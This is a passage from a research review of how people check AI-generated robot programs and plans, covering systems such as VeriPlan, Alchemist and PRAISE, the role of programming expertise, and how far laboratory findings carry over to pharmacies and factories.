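In *Cocoa* (2024), a system for planning work with an AI agent in a document editor, users also accepted most of the agent's proposed steps unchanged. They edited 28 steps, added 12 and deleted 4. Many of the proposed steps may have been good, so this doesn't show that users were careless.

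### Outside robotics: software that checks the plan against a person's rules

A person could state the rules that matter and have software check the plan against them, instead of reading every step. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VeriPlan* with 12 people and GPT-4. The system extracts rules from the user's request, translates them into formal logic and then back into ordinary English, so that the user can confirm each one. A program called a model checker then goes through every state in the plan and looks for broken rules. The language model gets up to three attempts to write a plan that passes.

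In one scenario, a counselor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counseling room, one at a time. Because of family conflicts, the second person can't be left alone with either of the other two. This is the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and the solution is to bring one person back:

1. Take the second person across.
2. Take the first person across, and bring the second person back.
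3. Take the third person across.
4. Return for the second person.

A model checker can reliably detect whether a proposed plan breaks the rules, but it doesn't show the user whether a better plan exists. In the paper's example, the user gives up after a few failed attempts and relaxes one of the rules, although a solution exists that breaks none of them. One participant said they had never considered bringing people back until they saw it in a plan.

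Participants could use a slider to set how strict each rule was. Below 100%, the software was less likely to include the rule in a check. Four of the 12 participants were unclear about what the numbers did. Three of these four still said the sliders let them communicate their priorities. One of the three set the rule against anyone traveling without an escort to 70%, as a form of negotiation. A person might reasonably take 70% to mean "fairly important" and not realize that the software might skip the rule.

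Participants rated the full system significantly higher than a plain language model for output quality (p = .0013), usefulness (p = .0257) and satisfaction (p = .0101). Lee and colleagues call the quality rating "performance", but it measures participants' opinions of the output, and the researchers did not report how many of the final plans were correct. One participant said that without the checker they might have accepted the model's answer if they hadn't been paying attention. That is a good argument for the checker, but the study doesn't show how many wrong answers the checker stopped people from accepting.

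A successor, *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replaced the sliders with two categories of rules. The plan must never break a hard rule, such as including vegetarian food, while a soft rule is a preference, such as a relaxing pace. The model checker tests the hard rules, and a language model uses one to five stars to rate how well the plan follows the soft ones.

Twelve everyday users planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner. They rated the full system significantly higher than a version without either kind of rule for plan quality, usefulness and satisfaction. They also needed significantly fewer rounds of fixing rules with the full system (p < .0001). This measures what people did, which ratings alone do not, but people might stop fixing rules either because the plan is right or because they believe it is. With hard rules only, they made even fewer corrections, partly because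 each check took about three minutes, which discouraged them from experimenting.

Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.12% for translating 36 rules into formal logic, and 97.4% for converting three plans into a form that the checker could read. These figures measure how closely the text matched a version written by a person, not the share of rules with the right meaning. For instance, one rule required someone to give the cook a snack during the cooking. The translation left out the part about cooking, so a plan that provided the snack after the cooking was over would have passed.

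Users could compare a plain-English version of each rule with what they had meant, but this gave them another text to check, and missing words are easy to overlook. Six of the 12 users were frustrated when the system misinterpreted a hard rule or missed a violation. One saw a plan receive five stars despite breaking hard rules. Users caught these failures, but the study doesn't show how many others they accepted. They expected hard rules to hold without exception, so an unnoticed failure could do more harm than having no checker if it led them to stop checking plans themselves.

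Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and an interior designer, then used U-Define for planning tasks from their own work. Their rules caused more verification failures because many involved budgets, quantities or durations that the system's logic couldn't express. They also had trouble remembering and entering all the rules they normally followed without thinking. Robot users could have the same difficulty. For example, a laboratory scientist may not think to write that a full cylinder should stay upright.

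There is some evidence that checking robot plans against stated goals improves them. Lee and colleagues cite work by Porfirio and colleagues in which a visual checker significantly improved robot plans that users had written themselves.

### Making people stop and think

A simpler option is to ask the person a question before they approve the plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-generated plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

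In the writing study, asking about assumptions did the most to stop people from accepting bad output, and it did not make the task more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. People found the "what if" exercise more helpful, so user ratings alone might lead a designer to choose the wrong question. Nobody appears to have tested questions about assumptions with robot programs. For the robot with two beakers, such a question might be which beaker the plan assumes the scientist meant.

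## How much does programming expertise matter?

Programming expertise seems to change how people correct a generated robot program, but nobody has shown how much it helps them notice that the program is wrong. The most direct evidence comes from the Alchemist study, in which Karli and colleagues had five life scientists and five roboticists program the same task. With only ten participants, individual results matter as much as averages.

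### Preparing a culture medium with beads

The life scientists were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in biology, chemistry and biophysics, and the roboticists were graduate students. The task was a mock version of preparing LB medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria. The robot had to pick up several graduated cylinders and pour their contents into a beaker. For safety, the researchers used beads instead of reagents and plastic containers instead of glass.

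Participants read a manual, watched a video and did a training task with an experimenter's help. During the main task, the experimenter stayed behind a divider and stepped in only after a serious system failure or after someone had worked alone for more than 45 minutes. Four life scientists and three roboticists took longer than 45 minutes, so some may have had help, but Karli and colleagues don't report who did.

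### How Alchemist guards against bad code

Alchemist's library has high-level functions, such as `pour`, and low-level ones, such as `move`. The high-level functions are meant for beginners because they give users less to get wrong.

Besides the reminders about pouring and returning home, Alchemist adds other instructions to people's requests. If a request contains "add", which people use to put a new object into the robot's virtual scene, the instruction is to take the object's position from a printed marker on the bench. If it contains "function", "generic" or "code", the instruction is to include an example of how to use any function the model writes. The researchers wrote these rules as they ran into problems, so a laboratory that wanted the robot to stir or weigh something would probably need new ones.

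After the model replies, ordinary software repairs common interpretation errors by adding missing imports, setting up the connection to the robot's software and checking the Python version. This spares life scientists some confusing error messages, but it can't detect whether the program uses the right beaker. One life scientist still ran into an import error.

For checking programs, the most important design choice was to hide the code editor by default, which Karli and colleagues did to avoid overwhelming people. If the explanation in the chat mentions the 500 ml beaker but the code names the 250 ml one, someone who reads only the chat can't discover the mismatch until they preview the movement or run the robot. The study did not measure how often the explanation and the code disagreed.

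### Similar times, different ways of working

The table shows times in minutes and seconds.

| Participant | Total time | Debugging | Errors | Opened editor | Used reusable functions | SUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life scientist 1 | 65:30 | 24:18 | 2 | No | Yes | 72.5 |
| Life scientist 2 | 35:12 | 0:00 | 0 | No | No | 52.5 |
| Life scientist 3 | 74:12 | 1:20 | 1 | No | No | 72.5 |
| Life scientist 4 | 91:11 | 32:06 | 5 | No | No | 12.5 |
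| Life scientist 5 | 49:05 | 10:35 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 70 |
| **Life scientists overall** | 63:02 | 13:40 | 1.8 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 56 |
| Roboticist 1 | 54:46 | 13:25 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 70 |
| Roboticist 2 | 121:07 | 14:21 | 1 | Yes | No | 62.5 |
| Roboticist 3 | 56:59 | 4:02 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 72.5 |
| Roboticist 4 | 41:22 | 0:00 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 80 |
| Roboticist 5 | 35:40 | 1:24 | 1 | No | Yes | 57.5 |
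| **Roboticists overall** | 61:59 | 6:38 | 1.8 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 68.5 |

On the project's website, Karli and colleagues present the similar total times as the main result and suggest that the real barrier for novices is the interface. In the paper, they are more cautious. They note that the life scientists already knew the task, while the roboticists knew about code and robots, so each group may have saved time on different parts of the work. The roboticists spent less time programming and debugging than the life scientists, but more time thinking or reading the manual (an average of 43 minutes, against 26 for the life scientists).

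A sample of ten people is too small to show that the two groups are equally fast. Individual times ranged from 35 minutes to two hours, so the true difference between the groups could plausibly be about 40 minutes in either direction. For each of two roboticists, the published times for programming, debugging and everything else add up to exactly 12 minutes more than the published total. If the totals are wrong, the roboticists' average should be about 67 minutes.

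The difference in debugging time is less clear than it appears from the averages. Two life scientists account for more than 80% of their group's debugging time. When each life scientist is compared with each roboticist, the life scientist debugged for longer in only 14 of the 25 pairs, with one tie.

Both groups had nine errors in total, but that doesn't mean they were equally good at finding errors, because the total depends on how many mistakes the model made as well as how many were found. Three life scientists and one roboticist had execution errors, which let a program run but make it do the wrong thing. The roboticists may have written requests that led to fewer of these errors, or they may have overlooked some.

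The groups differed more in how they handled errors. All four life scientists who had errors to fix debugged by prompting the model again, including the one who opened the editor. Another said, "I lack the confidence to examine the code." Four of the five roboticists edited the code directly.

Karli and colleagues also report that novices avoided reusable functions. One roboticist asked the model for a function called `pick_and_pour`, which would work with any container. The program could then use it like this:

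```
pick_and_pour("cylinder_100ml")
pick_and_pour("cylinder_250ml")
```

A life scientist instead told the robot to pour from one particular cylinder and put it back, because they weren't comfortable with coding and preferred to give direct instructions. But two of the five life scientists did use reusable functions, so it's a bit strong to say that the group avoided them. With a reusable function, a person can check the shared steps once, but a mistake in those steps will affect every pour.

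### What ten people can't show

The fourth life scientist's SUS score of 12.5 lowers the group's average from about 67, close to the roboticists' 68.5, to 56. The robot's vision and motion planning failed repeatedly for this participant, who complained that it "keeps knocking over things". These failures had nothing to do with the generated code, so programming skill would not have prevented them. It would be wrong to discard the score altogether, since real users will have bad sessions too, but it is very weak evidence about the effect of programming experience.

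The difference in editor use, one in five against four in five, could be due to chance. If the two groups were equally likely to open the editor, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 21% of the time (p = .21, two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups). But the study is too small to rule out a real difference. Even if 80% of all roboticists and 20% of all life scientists would open the editor, a study with five of each would find a significant difference only about 38% of the time.

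The statistical significance of the difference in debugging methods depends on one participant. None of the four life scientists who debugged edited the code, while four of five roboticists did (p = .048). But one of those four roboticists had no errors and no debugging time, and leaving that person out raises the p-value to .14.

It is also unclear how inexperienced the novices were. Participants rated their own skill from 1 to 5. The published averages for the life scientists are 2.42 for coding and 1.71 for robot coding, and the roboticists' average for coding is 4.25. None of these can be the average of five whole numbers, which is always a multiple of 0.2. Allowing for a small rounding error, the figures fit groups of seven and four, which would total eleven people, but only ten took part.

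The life scientists' ratings also vary too much for everyone in the group to have chosen 3 or less. The standard deviations are 1.51 and 1.25, so on each question at least one person in this "novice" group must have given themselves a 4 or 5.

### Programming, robots and the job

The life scientists and roboticists differed in at least three kinds of expertise, and each should help with different faults.

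| Expertise | Faults it should help a person find | Evidence from generated robot programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | A loop that stops too early, a situation the program doesn't handle, an edit that affects other steps | Alchemist compared two groups but did not count missed faults |
| Robots and motion | A target out of reach, a joint that moves too fast, a gap that could trap a hand | No comparison between people with and without this expertise alone |
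| The job | The wrong beaker, a missing mixing step, ingredients in the wrong order | Domain workers have taken part, but without a matching group who lacked their job knowledge |

Programming skill may matter less than expected for finding interpretation errors, because the computer reports them. It helps more with fixing them, though Alchemist already fixes some of them automatically. When checking programs, programmers should have their main advantage in finding logic errors, such as when a program delivers coffee but ignores mail.

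Even a very good programmer may not know that a robot's elbow can move fast when its arm is almost straight. Kim and colleagues put this kind of knowledge into their critics so that users don't need it. They conclude that the critics especially helped novices, but they did not compare novices with anyone else. One participant dismissed a correct warning after assuming the robot would work behind barriers. To judge that warning properly, the participant needed to know how people use collaborative robots, rather than how to code.

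Job expertise should help with faults that concern what the person meant or what the work requires. The Alchemist task probably gave the life scientists little chance to use it, because beads don't react with each other, evaporate or spoil, so a robot that poured them in a strange order would still produce a beaker of mixed beads. Gargioni and colleagues likewise had people from the pharmaceutical field define robot programs, but no one without that background. People may also fail to apply what they know about the job, as the marketing professionals did when they overlooked holidays.

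Most other studies of generated robot programs can't separate these kinds of expertise. The studies by Sato and colleagues and by Woods and Seifi, for example, included only beginners. That makes sense for testing a tool for beginners, but it leaves nobody to compare them with.

### Programming experience in ordinary software

Research on ordinary software can better isolate the effect of programming skill, because users don't also have to understand a robot. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who make software by describing it to an AI tool, running the result and asking for changes. A third were non-developers, a third beginners and a third professionals.

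Non-developers were significantly more likely than professionals to say that they prompted again instead of debugging by hand. They were also more likely than either other group to give up because they couldn't understand the code. This matches what the life scientists did with Alchemist, but in a much larger sample. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it, while the only respondents who said they never did were non-developers.

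The groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, though, and did not differ significantly in how far they agreed that they ran code without checking it or trusted code they didn't fully understand. Non-developers seem to know that the code may be wrong, but have fewer ways to respond.

Fawzy and colleagues then adjusted for how long people had used AI coding tools, how many hours a week they used them, and how much they coded without them. After this, a person's group no longer predicted how they checked or debugged. People who coded more on their own re-prompted less often and checked more. The result suggests that regular practice matters more than whether someone calls themselves a professional. Programming skill may still matter, because people acquire much of it by coding on their own.

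People also don't classify their own experience very consistently. Of 96 who did so twice, about four weeks apart, 25 gave a different answer the second time. And a survey can't show whether people who say they always check the code find the faults in it.

*Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) compared debugging by hand, with a rival tool and with iFix, a tool that helps people choose between proposed repairs by comparing how the program runs. Across all three conditions, performance depended significantly on programming expertise (p = .011). The effect on debugging time was significant with iFix (p = .010), borderline by hand (p = .050) and not significant with the rival tool (p = .31), so the interface may influence how much expertise matters. But all the students had been programming for at least two years, so the results may not apply to a life scientist who has never written code.

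*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) reviews other work and finds similar disagreement. In some studies, people with programming experience benefited more from using a language model. Others found no significant effect, and still others found that using AI made experts perform worse.

### Can a good explanation replace programming skill?

Alchemist relies on its explanations to make up for the user's lack of programming knowledge, so it matters whether beginners can tell a good explanation from a bad one. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), people rated various language models' explanations of program faults. Those with one year of programming experience gave higher ratings on all five measures than those with three years. The less experienced group also gave nearly the same scores to open-source and closed-source models, whereas the more experienced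 group scored them differently, especially on how concise and relevant the explanations were.

The paper takes the beginners' high ratings as a sign that the explanations are useful for teaching. They could also mean that beginners are easier to impress. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people find or fix the faults, so the ratings fit both interpretations.

In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru and Biswas (2026) gave 103 people Python error messages that a language model had rewritten to suit their level of skill. Participants found the new messages clearer and less demanding to read, but the messages did not significantly improve how many errors they fixed, how many attempts they needed or how quickly they finished.

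These participants knew there was an error because they had an error message. An Alchemist user who reads a clear explanation of a faulty program has no such warning. If clearer text doesn't reliably help people fix errors that the computer reports, there is little reason to expect it to reveal errors that the computer doesn't detect.

### People who can program but are new to robots

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The organizers randomly divided them into two teams, and only one could use Claude, Anthropic's language model. That team completed more tasks and took about half as long. It was the only team to make substantial progress toward a robot that could fetch a ball entirely by itself.

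This suggests that a language model can replace some knowledge of robots, at least for people who work at an AI company. It doesn't show that the model could also have replaced their technical skill. Ilie, Freeman and Troy report that the model the team used, Claude Opus 4.1, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot, so the people contributed something the model lacked. With only one team in each condition, it is hard to say what that was, and a particularly good team member could account for much of the difference between the teams.

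Researchers use labels for inexperienced people loosely. In a much larger study, *Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), 226 "new users" wrote instructions for a robot dog to cross a simulated grid with obstacles. All were master's students in robotics or mechanical engineering with a background in programming. They were new to prompting robots through a language model, but many of them would have counted as experts in the Alchemist study. Dicke acknowledges that they are closer to a best case than to the general public.

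The students used one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to plan increasingly difficult routes. It could plan the simple ones from a general goal. On complex routes, such as visiting four checkpoints in order without entering any square twice, the students had to do more of the planning and give the model specific directions. Planning a route takes spatial reasoning rather than knowledge of Python. The students could not revise their instructions after submitting them, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have found and corrected a bad route.

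*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) uses "expert" in yet another sense. Participants answered language models' requests for help with a robot that had run into trouble, and the "experts" were those who had reference information. They succeeded in 207 of 280 trials (73.9%), compared with 161 of 280 (57.5%) for the "novices". On retrieval tasks, the hardest tasks, the rates were 62.9% and 41.4%.

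That is a substantial difference for something that doesn't require years of training. The participants were helping a robot recover rather than checking a program, so a similar benefit for checking is only a possibility. An easy test with Alchemist would be to give half of the life scientists a page about the arm's reach, safe speeds and common planning failures. If they found more seeded errors than the others, a short written briefing could provide some of the missing expertise.

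## How far do the results carry over to workplaces?

Among the systems that use a language model, PRAISE comes closest to a real job, because its users work in the pharmaceutical field and its tasks come from a pharmacy. But no robot ran the users' programs, so the study can't show whether any of the programs would have worked.

### Nine people from the pharmaceutical field

PRAISE is for preparing galenic formulations, the medicines pharmacists make for individual patients. *Exploring the Adoption of Collaborative Robots for the Preparation of Galenic Formulations* lists nine steps for making a batch of capsules. A robot would do three of them: mixing the ingredients, filling the capsules in a grid and moving them into a container. A PRAISE program therefore consists of a mixing action, a grid and a container. The language model fills in the details of each part from the chat, and ordinary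 software is supposed to turn them into robot movements.

Gargioni's *Human-Robot Collaboration in Healthcare* gives the fullest description of the user study. The sessions took place by video call in September 2023 and lasted 30 to 40 minutes. Six of the nine participants were pharmacists. The others were doctoral students in virology and chemistry, and a nurse assistant who works in a pharmacy. The 2025 paper describes all nine as experts in galenic formulations, but the nurse assistant rated their own knowledge of the subject at 1 out of 5, and three others rated theirs at 3.

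After a five-minute introduction, participants had five tasks:

- define a mixing action that lasts 60 seconds at medium speed, with a spatula and a cross-shaped pattern;
- define a capsule grid with five rows and five columns;
- use the chat to create a preparation with this action, this grid and a new container;
- check the result in the block view, then change the time to 120 seconds, the spatula to a pestle and the grid to six by six;
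- create another preparation with the blocks alone.

All nine finished, and all valued the block view as a way to check the program. Two preferred it to the chat, partly because it resembled the worksheet they use in the laboratory. Three didn't know how to start the chat because they had taken its opening messages for a fixed part of the page and ignored them.

Some tasks required the robot's position or a photo from its camera, but the buttons for getting these returned stored data. The screen for running a preparation was only a mock-up.

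The instructions also gave participants nearly every value they needed, so checking the blocks mostly meant comparing them with a sheet of paper. Participants had little chance to use their job knowledge. In a real pharmacy, someone has to decide whether 60 seconds of mixing is enough for the particular powders. A PRAISE program also doesn't specify which ingredients go into the medicine or how much of each, because the pharmacist still weighs them by hand. The block view therefore can't reveal some of the most dangerous mistakes in a pharmacy.

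### What "no hallucinations" means with nine users

The 2025 paper reports that the language model produced no hallucinations, meaning nonsensical or false output, during the study. That is good news, but nine people are too few to rule them out. If a share $p$ of users would encounter a hallucination, the chance that nine randomly chosen users all avoid one is $(1-p)^9$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

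$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/9} \approx 0.28$$

So the true figure could be as high as about 28% of users (a one-sided 95% bound).

Each participant was also asked to create only one preparation in the chat. Suppose the model gets 2% of preparations wrong. Nine in a row would still all be correct about 83% of the time, but a pharmacy that made 200 preparations would have about four faulty ones.

The design of PRAISE probably helps too, because its model only has to fill in an action, a grid and a container, which leaves far less room for error than writing Python. The result therefore provides little evidence about Alchemist or RoboCritics.

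The chat had smaller faults. It sometimes confirmed a step without telling the user what to do next, and three people asked the researcher for help. It also sometimes left out the summary of the finished preparation until the user asked what came next. This omission matters because the summary is the first of the two checks in PRAISE. Gargioni also mentions rare cases of imprecise output and misread requests, so "no hallucinations" doesn't mean the chat made no errors.

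No participant is reported to have used the blocks to catch a mistake by the model. The closest case was a false alarm. Three people had named their mixing action "Mixing", and the chat replied that it would use the Mixing action for the Mixing step. They thought this looked wrong, checked the panel that listed the preparation, and found that it was right. It's encouraging that odd wording made people check, but a wrong grid size in a fluent sentence might not have.

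PRAISE's language model is GPT-4-turbo in the 2025 paper but gpt-3.5-turbo in the thesis. OpenAI announced GPT-4-turbo in November 2023, two months after the study, so participants must have used gpt-3.5-turbo. The paper may describe a later version of the system.

Gargioni and colleagues also looked at whether PRAISE suits its intended users. Three specialists in human-computer interaction judged that the system requires low or medium levels of computational thinking, and 20 healthcare workers and students who rated their own scored high on all five skills. Gargioni concludes that pharmacists should be able to use PRAISE without extensive training. This may be true, but people who rate themselves as good at evaluating solutions won't necessarily notice a faulty one. The specialists gave PRAISE only a medium rating for testability, because users can't simulate the program.

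### The systems before and after PRAISE

PRAISE grew out of CAPIRCI, an earlier system by the same group that combined chat and blocks without a language model. CAPIRCI's chat could process commands like "put 10 flasks in the box" but not pronouns or negation. In an experiment with 20 people new to robot programming, those who had both chat and blocks worked faster and succeeded more often than those who had only blocks.

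To get around the limited chat, Bimbatti and colleagues had ChatGPT write structured task descriptions in 2023, and in 2024 the group connected it to Blockly, Google's toolkit for block programming. Gargioni's *Empowering Users in Human-Robot Interaction through End-User Development and Large Language Models* presents PRAISE and this general-purpose system as parallel projects. In both, other software and a visual display help users check what the model produces.

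The general-purpose system later became ADMIRABLE, which adds a digital twin. Twelve people tested it in person with a small robot arm. They came from fields such as farming, economics and teaching, and most had no programming experience. Each person had about six minutes for each of five tasks, the last of which ended with a run on the real robot. Together they completed 59 of the 60 tasks in full and 70% of the remaining one. The mean SUS score was 80.8, higher than that of any of the language-model systems described earlier.

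The number of retries is more informative than the completion rate:

| Task | How people created the program | Total retries | People who retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up, shake and place a flask | Chat | 5 | 3 of 12 |
| 2. Choose a flask according to a sensor | Chat | 8 | 3 of 12 |
| 3. Repeat a pick-and-place | Chat | 6 | 4 of 12 |
| 4. Choose an action according to a signal | Blocks only | 22 | 10 of 12 |
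| 5. Choose a flask according to availability, twice | Chat, then blocks | 6 | 5 of 12 |

Tasks 2 and 4 both required a condition, but far more people needed another attempt on task 4, where they had to build it from blocks. The chat may well have helped on task 2, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the tasks differed in other ways and task 4 was the first that people had to build entirely from blocks.

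Two participants accepted suggestions from the chat without fully checking them, saying "the system knows more than me". Another called the simulation "quite useless" because the blocks were already clear enough, but most of the others found it helpful for spotting errors.

Before each run of the simulation, the user chooses whether the sensor detects a signal, so the run shows only one of the two possible outcomes. A confident user could easily overlook this weakness, test only the "signal" case, and never see a mistake in the other one, as with the coffee-or-mail task.

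None of the 12 participants who used the robot was a healthcare professional, and the group has tested pharmacists only without a robot. Gargioni says future tests should include real objects such as test tubes and pharmaceutical tools.

### Production programs have to cope with things going wrong

Factory workers who aren't programmers already adapt robot programs, usually in visual languages. *Assessing industrial end-user programming of robotic production cells* (Mayr-Dorn, Winterer and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled experiment that didn't involve a language model. Domain experts from the injection molding industry, which makes parts by forcing molten plastic into a mold, had to inspect and change realistic programs for a robot, a molding machine and other equipment.

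Participants used two visual languages, one based on sequential function charts (which show a process as linked steps) and one based on Blockly. They understood the programs about as quickly in both, which is a good result for the Blockly-based language, since only the other language was already familiar to them.

Participants had several kinds of difficulty whichever language they used, because physical movements and software signals were so closely interwoven. A robot in a production cell has to check whether the mold is open, signal to the next machine that a part has arrived and wait for a response. Mayr-Dorn and colleagues conclude that better language elements aren't enough, and that software should also suggest which elements to use and in what order. A language model might be good at this, but the worker would still have to judge whether the suggested signals were right.

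An earlier paper gives a sense of the scale. Mayr-Dorn, Winterer and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for using Block-Based Languages for Industrial Robot Programming*, converted a program that the machine manufacturer ENGEL and its customers use in production. It has 170 elements, including 32 conditional branches and 18 places where the robot does things in parallel. Much of this complexity comes from situations that laboratory tasks usually leave out:

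- on the first cycle, the molding machine contains no finished part to remove;
- the robot may fail to pick up or release a part;
- after an interruption, the robot may restart with a part still in its gripper;
- customers have different layouts, so the program needs many settings and places where they can extend it.

By comparison, a program can complete Alchemist's mock laboratory task without any instructions for what to do if the robot drops a cylinder.

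The 2021 paper also works through a typical change, adding a machine that engraves a serial number on each part. The robot has to check that engraving is switched on, wait for the engraver, put the part down and move away. It then sends a signal, waits again, collects the part and sends another signal. If engraving takes too long, the robot won't be back in time for the next part, and the program needs extra logic. A person who watched one simulated cycle could see every movement go well and still miss this timing problem.

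In a small trial of this change, people lost their place in the program and mixed up the two branches of a condition. They also had trouble with signals with similar names. Both the molding machine and the disposal station signal that the next part should be discarded, and participants couldn't easily tell which signal to use. This is the two-beaker problem again, but it is harder to notice because the arm may move normally until a faulty part arrives. The trial involved one of the paper's authors, a research employee and a few students, none of them domain experts, and Mayr-Dorn and colleagues treat it only as anecdotal evidence.

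### A dental manufacturer and two factories

As of December 2026, no published study appears to follow workers who program robots through a language model as part of daily production. In the closest field report, workers used ordinary block-based programming. SocietyByte's *When Workers Program the Robots* (2026) describes this project at Bien-Air Dental, a Swiss maker of dental instruments. One automated task now runs in production. After training workshops, the company's technicians began to reprogram the robot for new tasks, although they sometimes still need the project team's help.

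When something went wrong, workers often preferred to call technical support instead of stepping in themselves. The article attributes this to deliberate caution where mistakes are expensive, rather than to a lack of ability. That is plausible, but the article's three authors founded the company commercializing the system. The article also gives no numbers, including how many programs the technicians wrote or how many faults they or the support team found.

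If the explanation is right, laboratory studies leave out an important part of checking. A technician who thinks "this looks odd, I'll ask someone" has done something useful without identifying the fault. In most of the user studies, the same person would have had to find the problem, accept it or run out of time. Researchers could easily add "ask an expert" to the choices "run" and "reject" and see whether people choose it for the programs that need it.

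Factory representatives have other reasons to be wary of language models. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Cognitive Assistants in Factories*, Kernan Freire, Foosherian and colleagues (2023) built GPT-3.5 into two assistants that answer workers' questions, one for a textile factory and one for a detergent factory. Neither assistant programmed robots. Five factory representatives asked questions about their own production lines and judged the answers. The researchers then demonstrated the features to 22 people, including developers, researchers and representatives of three factories.

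The representatives were impressed by the accuracy of the answers, even to badly phrased questions. They sometimes got useless generic advice, usually because the assistant had too little information on the topic. They knew their production lines well enough to recognize a poor answer. A new worker, who needs the assistant more, would find this harder.

Their main worry was confidentiality. They feared that trade secrets could reach competitors through the model, and they didn't want their company's name attached to everything their employees typed. Most participants believed at first that OpenAI would train its models on whatever they sent. OpenAI did not do this by default with this type of access, but many representatives still hesitated to trust another company with their data. They were more open to models that run on a company's own computers, as AKE Technologies required in the RAPID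 case study, although in 2023 those models were much weaker.

Laboratory results may not carry over fully to a workplace, because a company may not use the model that the researchers tested. It may also withhold information that the model needs. If the model isn't given the names of the signals in a production cell, for example, it will have to guess them or prompt the user for them.

### Laboratory and workplace, point by point

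The table below compares typical study conditions with those at work. "Better" means the laboratory probably makes people look better at checking programs than they would be at work, and "worse" means the opposite. Most entries are inferences, because no study has measured the same people in both places.

| Laboratory condition | What differs at work | Checking probably looks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
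| Mostly young volunteers, often students | Wider range of ages, and more knowledge of the job | Better for using the software, worse for spotting job-related faults | Inference; two PRAISE users worried about how older colleagues would cope |
| Tasks of about ten minutes | Longer programs, often written by someone else, but also more time for important changes | Better because programs are short, worse because time is | ENGEL's program shows the difference in length; the effect on checking is inference |
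| Harmless materials | Medicines, reagents, expensive parts | Worse, if people take more care when mistakes matter | Inference, with some support from Bien-Air |
| Fixed scenes | Objects move, parts run out, machines restart | Better | ENGEL's program shows that these situations occur; the effect on people is inference |
| Experimenter nearby | Help may be slow or unavailable | Better | Three PRAISE users asked the researcher what to do; the effect on checking is inference |
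| No production pressure | A stopped line costs money | Better | Inference |
| One session | Use over weeks or months | Unclear, because practice helps but routine may make people careless | Improvement within a session has some evidence; the long-term effect is inference |
| Nobody else signs off | A colleague, integrator or quality inspector may check too | Worse for the whole workplace, unclear for the individual | Bien-Air's technicians call support; the rest is inference |

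These entries can't be combined into an overall answer because nobody knows how large each effect is. For example, a small benefit from people taking more care with real medicines wouldn't make up for a large loss of attention under production pressure.

The effect of time pressure is particularly hard to judge. The participants in the RoboCritics study also had to hurry, but they lost nothing by rejecting a program. In a factory, someone who rejects a sound program may have to explain why the line has stopped, which could make people approve more programs, both sound and faulty.

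A study with real reagents instead of the beads used in Alchemist would test job knowledge more fairly, but researchers would understandably hesitate to use reagents with novices.

In most of the experiments, a program runs a few times at most, but a pharmacy or factory may run the same one hundreds of times. Careful inspection is therefore more valuable at work, because a missed fault can spoil every batch. Some faults, like the wrist-joint problem in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, appear only after several cycles, so a ten-minute test would often miss them. At work they would eventually show up, and might halt production.

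A second person can make a big difference, but only if their check is reasonably independent. Suppose an operator misses 40% of faulty programs and a colleague also misses 40%. If they miss different faults at random, both will miss only 16%:

$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$$

If both people look at the same blocks and overlook the same hidden height, the figure could stay close to 40%. It could rise higher if each relies on the other to be thorough. The choice of second person matters because two pharmacists would probably overlook more of the same problems than a pharmacist and a roboticist would.

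Galenic preparation also has a later check by the pharmacist, who remains responsible for quality control. This check could catch badly mixed powder before a patient receives it, but it happens after the robot has moved, so it can't prevent a collision.

### When a new program needs a new safety assessment

Somebody at work also has legal responsibility for the robot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers changes to a machine after it enters service, including changes to software. It calls a change a "substantial modification" if three things are true:

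- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change;
- the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk;
- the risk calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or for additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the assessment that the machine still meets the safety requirements.

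Most edits in PRAISE would fall well short of this. A pharmacist who chooses another container from a list is using the system as its developers intended. It would be different if a new program made the arm move so fast that the cell needed a new light barrier wired into its safety controls, a change the manufacturer had not planned for. An end user might have trouble telling these cases apart, since both can begin with one sentence in a chat.

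Part 2 of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers whole robot applications and cells, so safety depends on the tool, the object and the task as well as the arm. A cobot may be harmless to the person next to it when it moves plastic capsules, but it is dangerous when it carries a blade or an open bowl of hot liquid. Changing the program can therefore raise safety questions even if nobody touches the hardware.

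Gargioni argues that PRAISE users don't need to deal with collisions, because objects stay in fixed positions and a collaborative robot (cobot) stops if something gets in its way. Many cobots detect an obstacle only by touching it, though, and a contact gentle enough for a person's arm could still tip over a bowl of powder. The pharmacy experts the group interviewed thought that robots could easily satisfy the regulations because people can keep them clean, but cleanliness doesn't prevent a robot from running the wrong program.

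It would be sensible for an integrator to set firm limits on speed, force and workspace, and let the end user change the program only within them. The end user would then check whether the robot does the right job, without having to certify that it is safe. Similarly, ENGEL's customers can adjust positions and speeds for a new product through settings, without access to the detailed program. None of the language-model studies tested whether such limits make end users better at checking that the robot does the right job.

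### Will better models make up for careless checking?

Newer language models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, which should make generated programs safer. But a person who sees one good program after another may check less closely and miss a larger share of the remaining faults.

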